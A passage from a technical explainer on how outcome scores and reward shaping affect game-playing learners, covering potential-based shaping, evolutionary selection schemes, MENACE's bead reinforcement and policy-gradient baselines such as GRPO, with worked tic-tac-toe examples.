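$$F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

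The learner gains points when it reaches a more promising position and loses points when it falls back to a less promising one. If a bicycle returns to where it started and there is no discounting, the points gained and lost cancel exactly.

The same cancellation works for any path, as one can see by writing out the extra rewards in a game with three steps. Each step is discounted by its distance from the start:

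$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)]$$

The first bracket contributes $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second contributes $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$. The terms in $\Phi(s_2)$ cancel in the same way, which leaves

$$\gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$$

This sum is called telescoping because the middle terms cancel, leaving only the potentials of the first and last positions, however long the game is. If the designer sets the potential of every final position to 0, the extra rewards add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$. Every strategy starts from the same position, so this total is the same for all of them, and their ranking doesn't change for the same reason that adding $b$ to every result didn't change it.

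Suppose $\gamma = 1$ and the potential is 0.3 whenever X holds the centre and the game is still going, and 0 otherwise. X gains 0.3 when it takes the centre and loses 0.3 on the last move. This gives the learner an early hint that the centre is promising, but the extra rewards add up to zero over the game whether or not X takes it.

Suppose the designer instead adds 0.3 for taking the centre and never subtracts it later. A player that avoids the centre averages 0.4 under the plain scores if it wins 60% of its games and loses 20%. A player that takes the centre in every game averages 0.2 if it wins 40% and loses 20%. The bonus raises the second player's average to 0.5, which puts it ahead of the first even though it wins fewer games.

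The potential has to be 0 in final positions, or adding it can change the best strategy. In an example from *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017), a learner chooses once between two goals. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Without discounting, the learner receives 1,000 for reaching the first goal and 110 for reaching the second.

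This mistake is easy to make in a board game, since a designer who writes a function to evaluate positions may apply it to finished games too. Any potential left at the end is in effect added to the outcome score. If won and drawn final positions have a potential of 0.5 and lost ones have 0, the plain scores become {1.5, −1, 0.5} when $\gamma = 1$, and the draw value rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Müller and Kudenko point out that the potential must also be 0 at the position where a training run cuts an episode off after a fixed number of steps.

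Their analysis also explains what goes wrong with a constant reward per move. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a potential of 1 in every unfinished position adds a reward of $0.9 - 1 = -0.1$ to each ordinary move, just like a small penalty for taking time. But the last move leads to a position with potential 0, so its extra reward is −1, and the discounted extra rewards total −1 in a game of any length. If the designer makes the penalty 0.1 on the last move as well, the total is about −0.27 over three moves and −0.41 over five, which gives shorter games an advantage.

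Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse, that any extra reward without this form can change the best policy in some environment. The notes *Reward Shaping* trace the original result to work by Porteus in 1975 and add that the converse depends on an assumption about the possible transitions between states. A bonus without this form can still be harmless in a particular game. Tic-tac-toe, for example, has a finite number of deterministic policies, so a small enough bonus for taking the centre could break ties between equally good policies but could never lift a worse policy above a better one. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by characterising the full set of transformations that preserve optimal policies.

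Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of all policies, because it shifts every policy's total score by the same amount. This is useful for a learner with limited capacity, because a small network may not be able to represent the best policy, and then the order of the policies it can represent matters.

### Shaping with more than one learner

In a game between two learners, there may be no single best policy, because each learner's best policy depends on what the other does. Game theorists look instead for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based shaping leaves the equilibria of a game unchanged. The proof uses the same telescoping sum. If the other players' strategies are fixed,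 shaping adds the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, to a player's total whichever strategy it uses. Its best reply therefore stays the same, whether or not the others receive extra rewards of their own.

Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved that the converse also holds for games with several players. If the extra rewards aren't potential-based, there may be a game in which they change the equilibria.

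Learners can end up at a different equilibrium even when a change to the scores leaves the set of equilibria the same. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a small game in which two learners share the payoff. The first learner can choose a safe branch that pays 9. Otherwise, each learner picks one of two actions, and they get 10 if their actions match and −10 if they don't. The safe branch and the two ways of matching are all equilibria. Each version of the experiment had 100 runs of 100,000 games.

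Without shaping, the learners settled on matching in 72% of runs. A potential that was high for matching raised this to 100%, and one that was high for *mismatching* lowered it to 0%. In the second case, the learners took the safe branch rather than mismatching, probably because the misleading hints led them into so many losses of 10 that they came to avoid the other branch.

Devlin and Kudenko then tried extra rewards that weren't potential-based. They gave 10 for entering the branch where the learners pick actions and 30 for mismatching, without subtracting these rewards later. The total reward was now 10 + 30 − 10 = 30 for mismatching and 10 + 10 = 20 for matching, and the learners settled on mismatching.

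In a two-player zero-sum game, a change of equilibrium matters less because all equilibria have the same expected score. Shaping might lead two tic-tac-toe learners to different openings, but perfect play would still end in a draw.

Grześ used the same matching game to show that potentials on final positions can create a new equilibrium. He gave the mismatched ending a large potential and every other position a potential of 0. If both learners receive this potential and there is no discounting, any value above 20 makes mismatching worth more than the 10 points they would get by matching. Neither learner can then gain by changing its action, although both still lose 10 points every time under the original scoring.

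## How do scores become selection pressure?

The best strategy under a given set of scores is the one with the highest expected score, but an evolutionary algorithm can't measure expected scores directly. Instead, it totals each player's scores over a limited number of games and applies a *selection scheme*, a rule for choosing which players survive or reproduce based on those totals. Two algorithms that score every game identically can therefore produce different players if their selection schemes differ.

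### From totals to offspring

In *fitness-proportionate* selection, a player's expected number of offspring is proportional to its total. Programmers often picture a roulette wheel on which each player has a slot as wide as its total, and each spin picks one parent. The chance that a spin picks player $i$, whose total is $f_i$, is

$$p_i = \frac{f_i}{f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_n}$$

Doubling every total doubles both the top and the bottom of this fraction, so the odds stay the same. Adding a constant to every total brings the odds closer to even. Here is what happens to the attacking and defensive players from the previous section, who totalled 16 and 8 under the plain scores:

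| Change to the totals | New totals | Odds that a spin picks the attacking player over the defensive one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 and 8 | 2 to 1 |
| Double them | 32 and 16 | 2 to 1 |
| Add 32 | 48 and 40 | 1.2 to 1 |
| Double them, then add 32 | 64 and 48 | 1.33 to 1 |
| Square them | 256 and 64 | 4 to 1 |

Multiplying every total by the same number doesn't change selection on its own, but it does once a fixed offset is added. An offset is hard to avoid if totals can be negative, because a slot on the roulette wheel can't have a negative width. Under {+1, −10, 0}, a total over 32 games can be as low as −320. If the designer adds 320 to every total, the attacking player's −20 becomes 300 and the defensive player's 8 becomes 328, so the defensive player has only 1.09 times as many offspring on average as the attacking player. A heavier penalty for losing can therefore weaken roulette-wheel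 selection, because it requires a bigger offset.

A type of player that is only slightly fitter than another takes many generations to replace it. Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, solved the equations for proportionate selection, leaving out mutation and chance. In each generation, the ratio between the numbers of the two types is multiplied by the ratio of their fitnesses. A type that starts as 1% of the population reaches 99% after about 13 generations if it is 2 times as fit as the other, about 50 if it is 1.2 times as fit, and about 100 if it is 1.09 times as fit.

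Other schemes use only the order of the totals:

- *Ranking* sorts the players and gives each a number of offspring that depends on its place.
- *Tournament selection* picks a few players at random, and the one with the highest total reproduces.
- *Truncation* keeps a fixed fraction of the players, such as the top half.

None of the changes in the table would affect these schemes, because the attacking player always stays ahead. In a tournament between two players, the worse type gets a place in the next generation only if both contestants belong to it, so its share of the population squares every generation. If the better type always has the higher total, even by a tiny margin, the worse type's share falls from 99% to 1% in nine generations. Goldberg and Deb showed that ranking has the same effect on average if the number of offspring falls linearly with rank, from two for the best player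 to none for the worst.

In a population of 256 players with fitnesses evenly spaced between 0 and 1, the formulas give a takeover time for the best player's descendants of about 10 generations under ranking selection and about 1,400 under proportionate selection. Proportionate selection takes longer because it weakens as the remaining players become similar in fitness. Squaring every fitness would cut its takeover time to about 700 generations but would not change the time under ranking selection.

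Fogel's scheme also used only the order of the totals, but it added some chance by comparing each network with just ten random rivals. Ignoring ties between totals, a network with a higher total than 60% of the others would survive about 73% of the time, whereas strict truncation would always keep it. *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms* (Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini, 2025) studied how much chance proportional, ranking and tournament selection each introduce, though in genetic algorithms generally rather than in game players.

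### Why the scores still matter when only the order counts

Even under ranking, the sizes of the outcome scores can matter because each network plays more than one game. If each played only one, any scores that put a win above a draw and a draw above a loss would rank the networks in the same order. Fogel's three sets of scores would then have produced the same survivors in every generation, given the same random numbers.

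The sizes of the scores begin to matter with two games. One win and one loss total 0 under the plain scores, the same as two draws. Under {+1, −10, 0} they total −9, worse than two draws, and under {+10, −1, 0} they total 9, better than two draws. All other pairs of results stay in the same order. The algorithm adds up the scores before it ranks, so their sizes determine how many wins make up for a loss.

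There are more such comparisons over 32 games, so more differences between penalties can affect who survives. But if a win scores 1 and a draw 0, any loss penalty above 31 ranks players by fewest losses, with wins only breaking ties. Penalties of 32 and 1,000 would therefore produce the same survivors. They wouldn't under roulette-wheel selection, even with the smallest offset that keeps every total from being negative.

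Modern *evolution strategies* often rank totals too. These algorithms keep a probability distribution over a network's weights, usually a bell-shaped one, instead of a list of players. They draw sample networks from it, measure their fitness, and shift the distribution towards the better ones. In the basic version, each sample affects the shift in proportion to its fitness, so one network with a total of −152 can have more influence than several with totals around 10. *Fitness shaping* replaces the raw totals with values that usually depend only on rank and are often zero for the weakest samples.

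*Natural Gradient in Evolutionary Games* (Jaćimović, 2022) describes the principle behind fitness shaping as invariance to any increasing transformation of the fitness. On a simple quadratic fitness function, the paper finds that the spread of the distribution shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ units of time without shaping, and exponentially with it. Shaping therefore reduces diversity rapidly, which could hurt if the population settles on a poor opening. The designer still has to choose a draw value, because shaping is applied after the scores from the games have been added up.

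### A small improvement in 32 games

Selection can favour an improvement only if it shows up in players' total scores, and luck can hide it. For example, a player might have a 40% chance of winning each of its 32 games, a 20% chance of drawing and a 40% chance of losing. Under the plain scores (1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss), its result in a single game has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.8. If the games are independent, its total has a variance of 32 × 0.8 = 25.6 and a standard deviation of about 5.1 points.

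If a mutation turns 5% of all games from losses into draws, it changes 1.6 games out of 32, so the average total rises by 1.6 points, or 0.32 standard deviations. Under {+1, −10, 0}, the same improvement raises the average total by 16 points. The variance for one game is 40.4 − 3.6² = 27.44, so the total over 32 games has a standard deviation of about 29.6, and the rise is 0.54 standard deviations. The table gives the results for other improvements and for the win-heavy scores.

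| Improvement in 5% of games | {+1, −1, 0} | {+1, −10, 0} | {+10, −1, 0} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses become draws | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Draws become wins | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Losses become wins | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

An improvement that raises a player's expected total by 0.32 standard deviations gives it about a 59% chance of finishing the tournament with a higher total than an otherwise identical player without the improvement, counting ties as half. A rise of 0.54 gives about 65%, and a rise of 0.05 about 52%. The expected gain grows in proportion to the number of games, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root, so raising 0.05 to 0.54 would take a hundred times as many games, or 3,200 per network.

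Under a heavy loss penalty, losing strategies can be expected to disappear first, because a network that avoids a few losses moves up the ranking more reliably than it would under the plain scores, while one that turns a few draws into wins barely moves. Mutations also tend to have several effects at once, because each offspring differs from its parent in every weight. If a mutation turns five draws into wins and one draw into a loss, the total rises by 4 under the plain scores but falls by 5 under the loss-heavy ones.

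Selection for winning returns once losses are rare, because most of the variation in the total scores came from losses. The next table shows the effect of turning 5% of games from draws into wins, for a player that still wins 40% of its games but loses fewer and draws more.

| Games lost | {+1, −1, 0} | {+1, −10, 0} |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| 5% | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| 1% | 0.56 | 0.25 |
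| None | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Under the loss-heavy scores, even a player that loses only 1% of its games gets less than half the signal for winning that it would get under the plain scores. This may be why the loss-heavy network that Fogel displayed never lost but missed wins it could have forced. In his experiment, the opponent's first replies followed a fixed schedule, so the total scores probably varied less than they would over independent games and the real signals were somewhat stronger, but the contrast between the loss-heavy and plain scores should still hold.

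### Why a large reward for winning isn't the mirror image

Judging by the first of these tables, networks scored with {+10, −1, 0} should do the reverse, learning to win first and to avoid losing later. Fogel's runs with win-heavy scores didn't show this, though a brief period of early winning could be missing from their learning curve. There are also reasons not to expect an exact reversal.

Probably most important, evolution moves players from losing towards winning. Under the loss-heavy scores, the large score goes to losses, which become rarer as the networks improve, and their noise goes away. Under the win-heavy scores, it goes to wins, which become more common. For a player with 80% wins and 10% losses under the win-heavy scores, turning 5% of games from losses into draws still gives a signal of only 0.07, and with 90% wins and 5% losses it gives 0.09. Even the best play against Fogel's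 opponent wins just under 30 games out of 32, so the noise from wins never quite disappears and selection against losing never fully returns.

Many improvements also turn losses directly into wins. For example, a network that learns to block a threat may survive long enough to make a fork of its own and win. The signal for such a change is almost the same under all three sets of scores, so the heavy reward for winning gives no advantage there.

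Mutations that help a player block are probably also more common than mutations that help it win. Blocking a line takes one move in the right square, while beating an opponent that blocks usually takes a fork, which needs several coordinated moves. A large reward for winning can't speed up evolution much if few mutations produce new wins.

### When selection favours risk

Ranking players by total score can also favor one that sometimes loses over one that never does, even when the loss penalty is heavy. Suppose one player draws all 32 games, while another wins 10% of its games, loses 1% and draws the rest. With +1 for a win, −10 for a loss and 0 for a draw, both average 0. But the second player finishes all 32 games without a loss 72% of the time, and it ranks above the first in about 70% of comparisons. Raising the penalty to 100 lowers the second player's average total to about −29 but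 leaves the 70% unchanged, because ranking ignores how far behind a player finishes.

Kolodny and Stern (2017) simulated this kind of choice in *Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics, life history*. Cautious individuals always received 10, and risk-takers received 5 or 15 with equal probability. When only the top 10% reproduced, risk-takers took over, because about half of them had 15 and could fill every place. When the top 75% reproduced, cautious individuals had the advantage, because all of them were sure to reproduce. When the top 50% reproduced, neither type did better, but if the gamble had the same average and gave the higher amount more often than the lower one, risk-takers won almost every run, much like the player above that rarely loses.

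Proportionate selection, by contrast, slightly favors caution. Suppose a population has one cautious individual that always scores 10 and one risk-taker that is equally likely to score 5 or 15. Both average 10, but the cautious one's chance of being selected is 10/15 if the gamble fails and 10/25 if it succeeds, which averages 53%. A high score raises the risk-taker's chance less than proportionally, because it also raises the total that the score is divided by.

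Hintze, Olson and colleagues found that this bias can shape a small population in *Risk aversion as an evolutionary adaptation* (2013, published in 2015 as *Risk sensitivity as an evolutionary adaptation*). In the 2013 version, each individual inherited a number $\chi$ and gambled once in its life, winning $1/\chi$ with probability $\chi$ and otherwise nothing. Every gamble therefore paid 1 on average, and a higher $\chi$ meant a safer gamble. Without selection, the average $\chi$ would have stayed around 0.5. In populations of 100 it rose to 0.69, averaged over 1,000 runs, while populations of 5,000 or more showed little or no preference.

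They explain the result with a formula by the biologist John Gillespie, in which effective fitness is the mean payoff minus the variance divided by the population size:

$$w = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{N}$$

A gamble with $\chi = 0.5$ has a variance of 1, which by Gillespie's estimate lowers fitness by 1% in a population of 100 and by 0.01% in a population of 10,000. In simulations of a safe strategy invading a population of 50, a reduction about half as large as Gillespie's estimate fitted the results best.

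Kolodny and Stern, by contrast, found the same slight advantage for caution at every population size from 10 to 1,000, with the cautious type taking over in 53% to 56% of runs. They attribute the disagreement to small differences between the models, and mutation is a likely one. Without mutation, the bias is weaker in a larger population, but one type also takes longer to take over, so the two effects roughly cancel. Hintze and colleagues gave 1% of offspring a new random $\chi$ in every generation, which could easily outweigh a weak bias.

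They also found that adding a baseline payoff to every result weakened the preference for safety, as an offset does in roulette-wheel selection. Repeating the gamble weakened it too, though populations of 50 still preferred safety with as many as ten repetitions. Fogel's networks each played 32 games and were selected by the rank of their total scores, so this bias probably doesn't explain any caution in his results.

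Other work finds that selection can favour either caution or risk. In *Pay-off scarcity causes evolution of risk-aversion and extreme altruism*, payoffs are so rare that most individuals have nothing. Any payoff puts an individual ahead of its neighbours, so evolution favours strategies that make sure of getting one. *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making* reports that adding more competing types to a finite population favours risk. Both results make sense if survival depends on finishing ahead of others, since the safest way to do that changes with how well the others are doing.

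### Paying more for a rare win

So far, a win has scored the same against every opponent. Rosin and Belew (1995), in *Methods for Competitive Co-Evolution*, proposed *competitive fitness sharing*, which pays more for beating an opponent that few others can beat. Lubberts and Miikkulainen (2001), in *Co-Evolving a Go-Playing Neural Network*, give the rule they used. If $X_i$ is the set of opponents that player $i$ defeats, and opponent $j$ loses $n_j$ times in all, the player's fitness is

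$$f_i = \sum_{j \in X_i} \frac{1}{n_j}$$

Under fitness sharing, each opponent is in effect worth one point, split equally among the players that beat it. A player that beats eight opponents gets 8 × 1/8 = 1 point if each of them also loses to seven other players. A player that beats only one opponent also gets 1 point if no other player beats that opponent. An ordinary count of wins would give the two players 8 and 1, and the second player would probably die out, along with its unusual skill. Fitness sharing lets that skill spread, but the skill adds less to a player's score once many players have it.

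No fixed set of outcome scores can do this, because the value of a win depends on what the rest of the population can do. The rule gives no points for a draw, even against a strong opponent. Luck could also be a problem, because a single lucky win against an opponent that almost never loses is worth nearly a full point.

Rosin and Belew tested fitness sharing and two other methods on Nim and three-dimensional tic-tac-toe. *Shared sampling* picks a varied set of opponents to play against, and a *hall of fame* keeps strong players from earlier generations as opponents. Lubberts and Miikkulainen used all three methods to evolve networks that played Go on small boards, then switched them off one at a time. The full system needed an average of 7 generations to beat gnugo, a rule-based Go program. It needed 12 without the hall of fame, 20 without shared sampling, and 29 without fitness sharing.

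Fitness sharing made the biggest difference. However, gnugo was a poor benchmark because its rules weren't designed for such small boards, and the averages are reported without any measure of how much the runs varied. The experiment also measured how soon the networks could beat one program, not how well they ended up playing.

Fitness sharing can't help if every player beats every opponent, or if no player beats any, because all the totals are then equal and selection can't favor any player. Researchers call this *disengagement*. *Caring versus Sharing* compares resource sharing, a standard way of maintaining diversity, with a method that withholds the highest fitness from opponents that win too thoroughly. In a simple matching game, the second method behaved quite differently from sharing and avoided disengagement by keeping the players' relative scores varied.

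## How do the scores affect how fast a reinforcement learner improves?

An evolutionary algorithm adds up the scores from many games before using them, but a reinforcement learner usually updates its policy after each game or small batch of games. The scores determine the size and direction of each update. Adding the same constant to all three scores doesn't change the best strategy, but it can change the updates and therefore how quickly the learner improves.

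### Beads in matchboxes

The effect is easy to see in MENACE, Donald Michie's matchbox machine, because its whole policy consists of beads that can be counted. Michie's 1963 paper *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* describes 287 matchboxes, one for each position that the first player can face if rotations and reflections count as the same. Each box held coloured beads, with one colour for each available square. To choose a move, the operator shook and tilted the box for the current position, and the first bead to reach the front gave the square. After a win, the operator added three beads of the chosen colour to each box used in the game. After a draw, the operator added one bead to each, and after a loss, removed the chosen bead from each.

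MENACE's box for the empty board held 12 beads, four each for the corner, the edge and the centre, so the chance of opening in a corner was 33%. The next table shows the chance that MENACE opens in a corner again after doing so once, under its own bonuses and under the plain scores {+1, −1, 0} used as bead counts.

| Result of the first game | MENACE's bonuses {+3, −1, +1} | Plain scores {+1, −1, 0} |
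|---|---|---|
| Win | 7 of 15 beads, 47% | 5 of 13 beads, 38% |
| Draw | 5 of 13 beads, 38% | 4 of 12 beads, 33% |
| Loss | 3 of 11 beads, 27% | 3 of 11 beads, 27% |

Doubling the plain scores and adding 1 gives MENACE's bonuses, so the draw value is 1/2 in both cases and the best strategy is the same. But a draw makes MENACE more likely to repeat its moves, while under the plain scores a draw doesn't change how likely they are.

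This matters most against a perfect opponent, which MENACE can never beat. The opening box then runs out of beads when losses outnumber draws by 12. Under the plain scores, it would run out after 12 losses, however many draws came in between, because draws would add no beads.

Even with the draw bonus, a box can run out of beads. *Menace*, an article in Chalkdust magazine, describes how Oliver Child simulated the machine against a perfect program. The machine lost so often at first that some boxes emptied, including the one for the empty board. Child fixed this by putting more beads in that box, but the machine then learned more slowly. If the box starts with 24 beads instead of 12, for example, a loss lowers the chance of the same opening from 33% to 30% rather than to 27%.

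The draw bonus also has a drawback. If the machine can draw every game with any opening, the chance of the opening it picks rises from 33% to 38%, and each of the other two falls to 31%. Each opening's chance rises a third of the time and falls by about half as much two thirds of the time, so on average it stays at 33%. But the changes accumulate, and the machine comes to favour some openings only because their beads happened to come out early. After many games, an opening's chance will typically be about 13 percentage points away from a third. Under the plain scores, the three openings would stay equally likely.

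Michie also wanted late moves to change faster than early ones, since a late move is more likely to have caused the result, so he put fewer beads of each colour in the boxes for later moves. Each colour had four beads in the box for MENACE's first move, three for its second, two for its third and one for its fourth. A box for the fourth move might hold three beads, one for each open square. A loss removes the only bead for the chosen move, so MENACE never makes that move again in that position, and a win raises the move's chance from 33% to 67%. This is a crude solution to the credit assignment problem, and it goes wrong in games like the fork game from the first section, where the mistake came first.

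### Premature conclusions

Michie then had a version of the machine programmed on a Pegasus 2 computer, which played both sides at about a game a second. The program multiplied the odds of each chosen move instead of adding beads. A move with a 40% chance of being chosen has odds of 2 to 3. With a multiplier of 2, a win doubles them to 4 to 3, a 57% chance, and a loss halves them. The multiplier was larger for moves nearer the end of the game.

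In two runs in which the first player learned against random play, the program improved but never became infallible. Michie was fairly sure that he had made the reinforcements too strong. The machine had "jumped to premature conclusions", he wrote, and it never fully unlearned them. Child's machine, also trained against a random player, sometimes made irrational moves, probably because they had once led to lucky wins.

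A small calculation shows how strong reinforcement can do this. Suppose the program has two moves to choose from, and uses a multiplier of 2. Move A wins 80% of the time and loses otherwise, while move B wins 90% of the time. Choosing A shifts the odds towards A by an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 doublings, and choosing B shifts them towards B by 0.8 doublings. If the program chooses A with probability $p$, the odds move towards A on average when

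$$0.6\,p > 0.8\,(1-p)$$

If the two moves start out equally likely, a single win with A, the worse move, raises its chance $p$ to 67%. When $p$ is above 57%, the program on average becomes even more likely to choose A, because it rarely tries the better move and usually wins anyway. A smaller multiplier would help, because A would then need several lucky results in a row to get past 57%.

### Michie's moving baseline

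Michie's own improvement was to compare each result with the average of past results, which is now called a *baseline*. He wrote that a draw should obviously be rewarded when the usual outcome is defeat and punished when the usual outcome is victory. In the revised program, a win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and $\mu$ is a weighted average of past results in which recent games count for more. If $M$ is the ordinary multiplier for a move at some stage of the game, the program now multiplies the odds by

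- $M^{1-\mu}$ after a win
- $M^{-\mu}$ after a draw
- $M^{-1-\mu}$ after a loss

With $M = 2$, the multipliers come out as follows.

| Result | Usually loses ($\mu = -0.6$) | Breaks even ($\mu = 0$) | Usually wins ($\mu = 0.6$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 3.03 | 2 | 1.32 |
| Draw | 1.52 | 1 | 0.66 |
| Loss | 0.76 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

The same draw, with the same score, can push the policy in opposite directions at different times in training. For example, if a move that leads to a draw has a 33% chance of being chosen, that chance rises to 43% if the program has been losing and falls to 25% if it has been winning.

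The baseline also fixes the problem with moves A and B. Because the program usually wins, a win now counts for little and a loss counts heavily. If $\mu$ has caught up with the program's current average, choosing A makes A less likely on average, because A does worse than the average of the two moves. Choosing B makes B more likely on average. The odds therefore tend to shift towards the better move at any value of $p$, although an unlucky run can still shift them towards the worse one.

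Once the average has caught up, adding a constant to all three scores no longer has any effect, because the average rises by the same constant. Doubling the scores still has the same effect as squaring $M$.

Michie ended the paper by promising a systematic study of these settings, which would have been an early experiment on the question Fogel later took up. He doesn't seem to have published it in that series. The second part of *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning* (Michie, 1982) came out 19 years later and was about rule-based learning and whether people can understand the results. The Chess Programming Wiki lists a 1966 chapter by Michie on "game learning automata", which may contain some of the promised results.

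### Baselines in policy-gradient methods

Modern *policy-gradient* methods use the same idea. They adjust a policy's probabilities directly, usually through the weights of a neural network. After a game with score $R$, the basic method, REINFORCE, changes the weights $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

for each move $a$ made in a position $s$. Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of the move, the symbol $\nabla_\theta \log \pi$ stands for the direction that makes the move more likely, $\alpha$ sets the size of the step, and $b$ is the baseline. A score above the baseline makes the move more likely, and a score below it makes the move less likely. The difference $R - b$ is called the *advantage*.

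The baseline doesn't change the average step. The probabilities of all the moves add up to 1, so raising one lowers the others, and if every move is pushed up in proportion to how often the policy chooses it, the pushes cancel:

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

But the baseline does change how much the steps vary from game to game. Suppose a policy chooses between two equally likely moves, and the first always wins while the second always draws. The table shows the change in the policy's preference for the winning move after one game, leaving out $\alpha$.

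| Scores and baseline | After choosing the winning move | After choosing the drawing move | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win 1, draw 0, no baseline | +0.5 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Win 11, draw 10, no baseline | +5.5 | −5 | +0.25 |
| Win 1, draw 0, baseline 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

Adding 10 points to both scores doesn't change the average update, but it makes individual updates vary much more, and a learner that happens to draw first gets a strong push in the wrong direction. With a baseline of 0.5, the learner gets the same update from either game. Noisier updates require smaller steps to keep the learner from settling on a choice too early, so a poorly chosen constant can slow learning a lot.

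The best baseline usually depends on the position. A draw is a good result from a lost position and a bad one from a won position. PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, therefore trains a second network to estimate each position's value and uses that estimate as the baseline.

### Comparing results within a group

GRPO, a method that many researchers use to train language models, avoids the second network. It samples several attempts at the same problem and compares them with each other. If $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, an attempt with reward $r_i$ has the advantage

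$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

The formula works just as well for a group of tic-tac-toe games from the same position, though its designers didn't intend it for that game. Suppose the group has one win, one draw and two losses.

| Result | {+1, −1, 0} | {+1, −10, 0} | {+10, −1, 0} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | +1.51 | +1.09 | +1.73 |
| Draw | +0.30 | +0.90 | −0.43 |
| Each loss | −0.90 | −1.00 | −0.65 |

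The loss-heavy scores push the learner almost as strongly towards the draw as towards the win, while the win-heavy scores push it away from the draw.

As with the gambles discussed earlier, the draw's advantage is positive if the draw value is greater than the share of wins among the decisive games. Here one of the three decisive games is a win, so the advantage is positive if the draw value is above 1/3. As the learner improves, it wins a larger share of its decisive games, and it starts to avoid draws instead of repeating them once that share passes 1/2 under the plain scores, 10/11 under the loss-heavy scores or 1/11 under the win-heavy scores. A learner with a heavy loss penalty therefore keeps reinforcing draws until it hardly ever loses, while one with a large reward for winning starts to avoid them almost immediately.

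Subtracting the mean removes any constant added to the scores, and dividing by the standard deviation removes their scale. The advantages therefore depend only on where the draw score falls between the loss and win scores, so MENACE's {+3, −1, +1} would give the same advantages as {+1, −1, 0}.

When only two results are possible, the gap between their scores doesn't affect the advantages. *F-GRPO* (2026) notes that researchers typically score a right answer 1 and a wrong one either 0 or −1. In a group with one right answer and three wrong ones, both choices give the right answer +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, as would a penalty of −10. The size of each advantage depends only on how rare the result is. With one right answer out of eight, the right one gets +2.65 and each wrong one −0.38. With seven right out of eight, each right one gets +0.38 and the wrong one −2.65. As in Michie's program,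 an unusual result leads to a larger adjustment than a common one.

If all the attempts in a group have the same result, every advantage is zero and the learner learns nothing from them. A tic-tac-toe player that always draws would stop changing, whatever the score for a draw.

### The size of the scores

Without this kind of normalisation, the size of the scores matters too. Doubling all three scores in REINFORCE doubles every step, just as doubling $\alpha$ would. A value table is less sensitive, because if the designer doubles both the scores and the starting entries, every entry stays twice what it would have been and the learner makes the same moves.

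Networks that estimate values are harder to deal with because they learn by reducing their prediction errors, and larger scores lead to larger errors and so larger steps. The gap between a win and a loss is 2 points under {+1, −1, 0} and 11 under {+1, −10, 0}, so squared errors, which many of these networks minimize, can be about 30 times as large under the second set. Switching from the first set to the second without changing the step size may therefore make learning unstable, and switching the other way may make it needlessly slow.

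Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021), in *Return-based Scaling*, found that such differences are often very large. Across 57 Atari video games, the errors differed by up to ten orders of magnitude, and their sizes could also change a lot during training. Limiting every reward to a fixed range is a common remedy, but it can change which policy is best. Schaul and colleagues instead divided each error by an estimate of its typical size, calculated from the rewards seen so far. This helped most when one network had to learn several targets of very different sizes.

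### Starting values and exploration

Adding a constant to the scores can also change which moves a learner tries. *Q-learning* keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for every move $a$ in every position $s$, and usually makes the move with the highest estimate. Programmers often start all the estimates at 0, which can be high or low depending on the scores.

Take three versions of the plain scores, all with a draw value of 1/2:

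- Under {0, −2, −1}, a move that the learner has never tried looks as good as a certain win. Any move that has led to a draw or a loss looks worse than the untried ones, so the learner tries those next. These starting values are *optimistic*.
- Under {+1, −1, 0}, an untried move looks as good as a draw.
- Under {+2, 0, +1}, an untried move looks as bad as a certain loss. Once a move has led to a draw, the learner has no reason to try anything else, even if another move would win. These starting values are *pessimistic*.

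Without discounting, subtracting 1 from every score has exactly the same effect as adding 1 to every starting estimate. All the true values fall by 1, so estimates that start at 0 are one point higher relative to them.

Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, applied this idea to neural networks, with the constant added at every step. If the task never ends and the discount factor is $\gamma$, a constant $b$ per step changes every true value by

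$$b + \gamma b + \gamma^2 b + \dots = \frac{b}{1-\gamma}$$

With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, adding a constant $b = -0.1$ to every reward lowers every value by 1. In one experiment by Sun and colleagues, the learner starts in the top left corner of a maze and gets a reward of 1 only when it reaches the bottom right corner. With ordinary rewards, nothing guides it until it first reaches the goal by accident. With a negative constant added, every move it tries comes to look worse than the ones it hasn't tried, so it keeps moving into new parts of the maze. It learned much faster this way than with ordinary rewards, and faster than with a bonus for places it had rarely visited. Sun and colleagues point out that such a bonus can't attract the learner to a move until it has made that move once.

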